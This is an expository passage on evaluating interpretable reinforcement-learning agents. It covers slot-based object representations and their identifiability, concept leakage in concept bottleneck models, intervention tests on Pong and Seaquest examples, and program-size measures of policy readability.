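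Slots have no named values to compare, so researchers usually score their outlines. The common score, the adjusted Rand index, measures how often the slots and the true outlines agree on whether two pixels belong together, rescaled so that random grouping gets 0. It doesn't measure what a slot's vector contains, so the vector for a ball could also contain the position of a paddle without changing the score.

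In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) introduced a score for how well each slot represents one object and no others. They match each slot to an object and measure how well the slot predicts that object's properties, using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Then they subtract the slot's highest $R^2$ for any other object. If a slot predicts the ball with 0.95 and the paddle with 0.30, it scores 0.65. This only works on scenes where the objects vary independently. In Pong, a slot that held only the ball would get a low score, because the opponent's paddle follows the ball and the slot would therefore predict the paddle almost perfectly too.

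### When slots provably match objects

Brady and colleagues also proved the first theorem about when a network that learns without labels must end up with one object per slot. Such a result is called an identifiability theorem. It makes two assumptions about how objects produce an image:

- **Compositionality.** Each pixel depends on at most one object.
- **Irreducibility.** No object divides into two parts that share no information.

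The second assumption can be made precise with an example. Suppose an object has three properties (two coordinates and a size), and its pixels are split into a left and a right half. The rank of each half is the number of independent ways its pixels can respond to small changes in the properties. If all three properties affect both halves, each half has rank 3, and so does the whole object. The rank of the whole is then less than the sum of the halves' ranks, which is 6, so the halves share information and belong together. If the left half depended on two of the properties and the right half only on the third, their ranks would be 2 and 1. These add up to 3, the rank of the whole, so the theory would treat the halves as two objects.

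The network must also have an encoder that loses no information, a decoder in which each pixel depends on only one slot, and slots with exactly as many numbers as each object has properties. The proof then works by counting. If one slot drew half of object A and half of object B, it would need 3 + 3 = 6 numbers, but it has only three. The network would have to lose information or let some pixels depend on a second slot, and the conditions rule out both.

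The objects don't need to be statistically independent, which matters because real objects rarely are. For instance, a scene with a coffee cup is more likely to contain a table.

The guarantee is that each slot contains all the information about one object and none about the others. It does not fix the order of the slots or how each slot encodes its object, as long as the encoding is reversible. For example, a slot might represent a ball at (80, 100) as (180, −20), the sum and difference of its coordinates. The ball's position can be recovered from these numbers, but neither one is its height. Brady and colleagues leave identifying individual attributes to future work.

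To measure how far a decoder $f$ is from compositionality, they use

$$C = \sum_{n} \sum_{k < j} \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k} \right\rVert \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_j} \right\rVert$$

where $f_n$ is the value of pixel $n$ and $z_k$ is slot $k$. A pixel that responds to one slot with a strength of 0.5 and to another with 0.2 adds 0.1. A pixel that responds to only one slot adds nothing.

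Brady and colleagues trained 180 models on artificial data that met the assumptions. All the models with both a low $C$ and a low reconstruction error separated the objects well. They then trained Slot Attention and two other methods on simple images of two to four coloured shapes. The same pattern generally held, even though each slot had 16 numbers to describe a shape with only five properties. But the slots also contained information about other objects. Brady and colleagues suspect that the decoder does not use this extra information, which would explain how outlines can look right even when slots mix objects. A policy that reads the slots may still use it, so deleting the paddle's slot may not hide the paddle from the agent.

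Real images also break the assumptions when one pixel depends on two objects, as happens with glass, reflections, and edges where one object covers another. Most slot decoders produce the same picture whatever the order of the slots, so the picture doesn't determine which slot holds which object. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) builds on the same two assumptions and states their guarantee for the range of scenes covered in training. It addresses the further problem of whether the slots stay separate in new combinations of objects.

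### What a soft value can smuggle

Completeness is easiest to test with the true concept values. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) recommends training several predictors on these values, from a linear one to more flexible ones. If even the most flexible predictor does badly, the concepts leave out something the task needs. One can also search an agent's recorded play for moments with identical states but different outcomes.

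An incomplete list is a particular problem when the extractor and the policy learn together, because the network can hide the missing information in the values it does have. Suppose a Seaquest agent has a concept called "enemy is close" but none for oxygen. The concept is a soft value between 0 and 1, which a reader takes as a probability:

| Enemy close? | Oxygen low? | "Enemy is close" | Right action |
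|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.10 | Stay down |
| No | Yes | 0.01 | Surface |
| Yes | No | 0.90 | Stay down |
| Yes | Yes | 0.99 | Surface |

With a cut-off at 0.5, the concept is right in all four cases. But the policy can surface whenever the value is below 0.05 or above 0.95, and so respond perfectly to an oxygen level that does not appear in its state. If someone corrects the value to exactly 0 or 1, the submarine always surfaces.

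Researchers call this concept leakage. Parisini and colleagues measure it as

$$\text{CTL} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}; y) - I(c; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the soft value, $c$ the true label and $y$ the decision. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the decision. If the four cases in the table are equally common, the true label reveals nothing about when to surface, the soft value reveals one bit, and the decision has one bit of uncertainty. The score is 1, the maximum.

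Leakage happens in practice, at least in image classifiers, which are the subject of most studies of it. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to recognize fours and fives using only images of other digits, so the right answer was always "no". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two soft values. It should have done no better than chance, which is 50%, but it reached 69%. Although the first network had never been trained on odd and even, its soft values still varied slightly with what the digit looked like.

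In one toy problem, a network had to decide whether at least two of three properties were true. A predictor given only the true values of two properties could reach an AUC of at most 0.875. A network with concepts for only those two reached 0.999, and each of its two concept values predicted the missing property with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare value for the missing property did not reliably help, and in a separate experiment, neither did forcing the values to be uncorrelated.

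Ordinary accuracy scores don't show whether a readable state means what its labels say. Parisini and colleagues compared two networks that both identified every concept and every class correctly in images of simple 3D shapes. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one network did as well as a predictor trained on true concepts, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower. The networks differed only in how strongly training had penalized errors in the concepts.

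Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Leakage also increased in 7 of 9 comparisons when the final step was a linear formula and the task was not linear. This is a problem for anyone who wants both a readable policy and a readable state, because a rule that is too simple for its task can push the complexity back into the state's values. INSIGHT, the agent by Luo and colleagues, would be a good candidate for a leakage test because it trains its extractor together with a policy made of equations.

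*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. If the model still predicts well, it can't be getting its information from the concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) takes the concepts least related to the task and compares predictions made from their true values with predictions made from the network's values. If the network's values give better predictions, they carry information about the task that the concepts themselves don't, which is called leakage.

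### Should leakage go?

The simplest remedy is to round every value to 0 or 1. In the Seaquest example, 0.90 and 0.99 both become 1, so the message disappears. Mahinpei and colleagues warn, however, that many rounded values together can still describe much of the data. Other remedies change the training. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains each value to hold only information about its own concept. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalize the total information the concepts keep about the image.

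On a standard set of bird photos, Galliamov and colleagues' penalty reduced one leakage score of a common type of network from 4.7 to 2.0, and the share of correctly named species rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. When they removed the most useful half of the concepts, the score was 16.3 without the penalty and 13.3 with it. Keeping the full list of concepts therefore lowered the score far more than the penalty did. The score is also doubtful, because Parisini and colleagues found that it varies a lot between repeated measurements and is well above zero even for networks designed so that they cannot leak.

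*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. With 22 concepts for the bird photos, a network without leakage identified the species with 47.6% accuracy. A network with 500 additional unlabelled values reached 73.3% and recognized the concepts about equally well. Its training also penalized mistakes it made when all its predicted concepts were replaced with their true values, so it learned to respond sensibly to corrections. On average, about 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted values for each species matched those in the network without leakage, compared with 4.5 between two networks without leakage.

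People rarely correct every concept, though. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained networks in this way with 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. In 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. An extra penalty for harmful corrections reduced this to 51.4%. Most of the harm was very small, but a person who fixes a wrong value would not expect any.

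Espinosa Zarlenga's position makes sense if the aim is an accurate classifier that experts can correct. It is less convincing if the aim is to find out why an agent acted, because nobody can read the 500 unlabelled values. OC-STORM involves the same compromise because it receives an image of the whole screen as well as object vectors.

### Changing a value to see whether the agent uses it

A network may show no leakage because it ignores its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores for four kinds of concept network. One kind scores almost zero because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

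To find out whether an agent uses a value, one has to change it, and the result is most informative if the experimenter writes down the expected change beforehand. In the invented Pong state, where the agent's paddle is at height 96, two predictions should hold if the agent follows the ball:

- With the ball moved up from 100 to 90, the paddle goes up instead of down.
- With the opponent moved down from 90 to 110, nothing changes.

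An agent that follows the opponent fails both tests. It is already moving up, so moving the ball doesn't change what it does, and it turns around when the opponent moves. Reading the list could not have distinguished the two agents, because both receive the same correct numbers. An importance map could not have distinguished them either. Saulières notes that explanations of this kind, which identify what would have to be different for the agent to act differently, are under-represented in reinforcement learning research.

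Few published tests specify the expected change this precisely. *Prism* (2026) studies an agent that plays the board game Go through a layer of learned concepts. In 500 positions, it replaced the active concept with each of five others in turn, and the agent chose a different move in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases. It also substituted random moves for those that one concept, known only as C16, led to. The agent's win rate against a standard Go program fell from 100% to 51.8%, although C16 was active in only 15.4% of positions. These results show that the concepts influence play, but not that a concept means what someone might call it.

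*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) tested agents for leakage in the multiplayer game Clean Up. At every step, it replaced all of each agent's concept estimates with the true values, which would have ruined the Seaquest agent above. Across 100 test runs, the reward fell only slightly, so the estimates probably carried little hidden information. An agent that ignored one of its concepts would also pass, so this test complements the kind used for Pong but can't replace it.

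The same approach works for transition models. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a world model predicts the next camera image through named concepts. Setting "moka pot" to 0 made the pots fade from the predicted image, and setting "pan" to 1 made a pan appear. Both changes match the labels, though they come from a single scene.

Changing part of a state can make it impossible. If an experimenter changes the ball's current position but not its previous one, the ball appears to jump, and the policy's reaction is weak evidence of how it behaves in normal play. Verghese and colleagues suspect that such unfamiliar combinations of values cause much of the harm from partial corrections.

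### Asking people, or measuring programs

None of these tests shows that a person understands the agent better. In 2020, Prashan Madumal and colleagues published an experiment in which 120 people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and received explanations of the agents' behaviour. Explanations built on a causal graph of named game variables helped people predict the agent's next action more than two simpler kinds of explanation did. This supports using named variables with causal links, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the readable state. A direct test would show one group the object list and another the screen, and ask both to predict the agent's next action.

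User studies are expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, proposed a way to compare policies without people. They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks, including decision trees, linear formulas and tiny neural networks. They then rewrote policies as plain Python programs with every operation written out, and took two measurements:

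- The time to compute one action stands for the effort of working out a single decision by hand.
- The size of the program in bytes stands for the effort of reading the whole policy.

Writing out the operations was necessary. Without it, large and small policies of the same type got almost the same values.

Trees were faster than neural networks because a decision follows only one path through the tree. A neural network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between reward and readability was a tree in Pong but a neural network in a game about landing a spacecraft. In Seaquest, where the object list had 180 numbers, none of the small policies reached the target score. Across all tasks, the length of the state best predicted how readable a good policy would be, which is a reason to keep object lists short.

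Kohler and colleagues argue that the measurements are sound partly because they agree with older user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models made of equations. However, those studies compared types of model, and nobody read the 40,000 policies.

A more serious objection is that time and bytes measure size rather than understanding. Kohler and colleagues' example program calls its inputs `s[0]` and `s[1]`. It would be just as short and fast if these were the brightness of two pixels instead of a position and a speed, but a reader would learn nothing from it. The measurements also can't detect a shortcut, since a rule comparing the agent's paddle with the opponent's is exactly as long as one comparing the agent's paddle with the ball.
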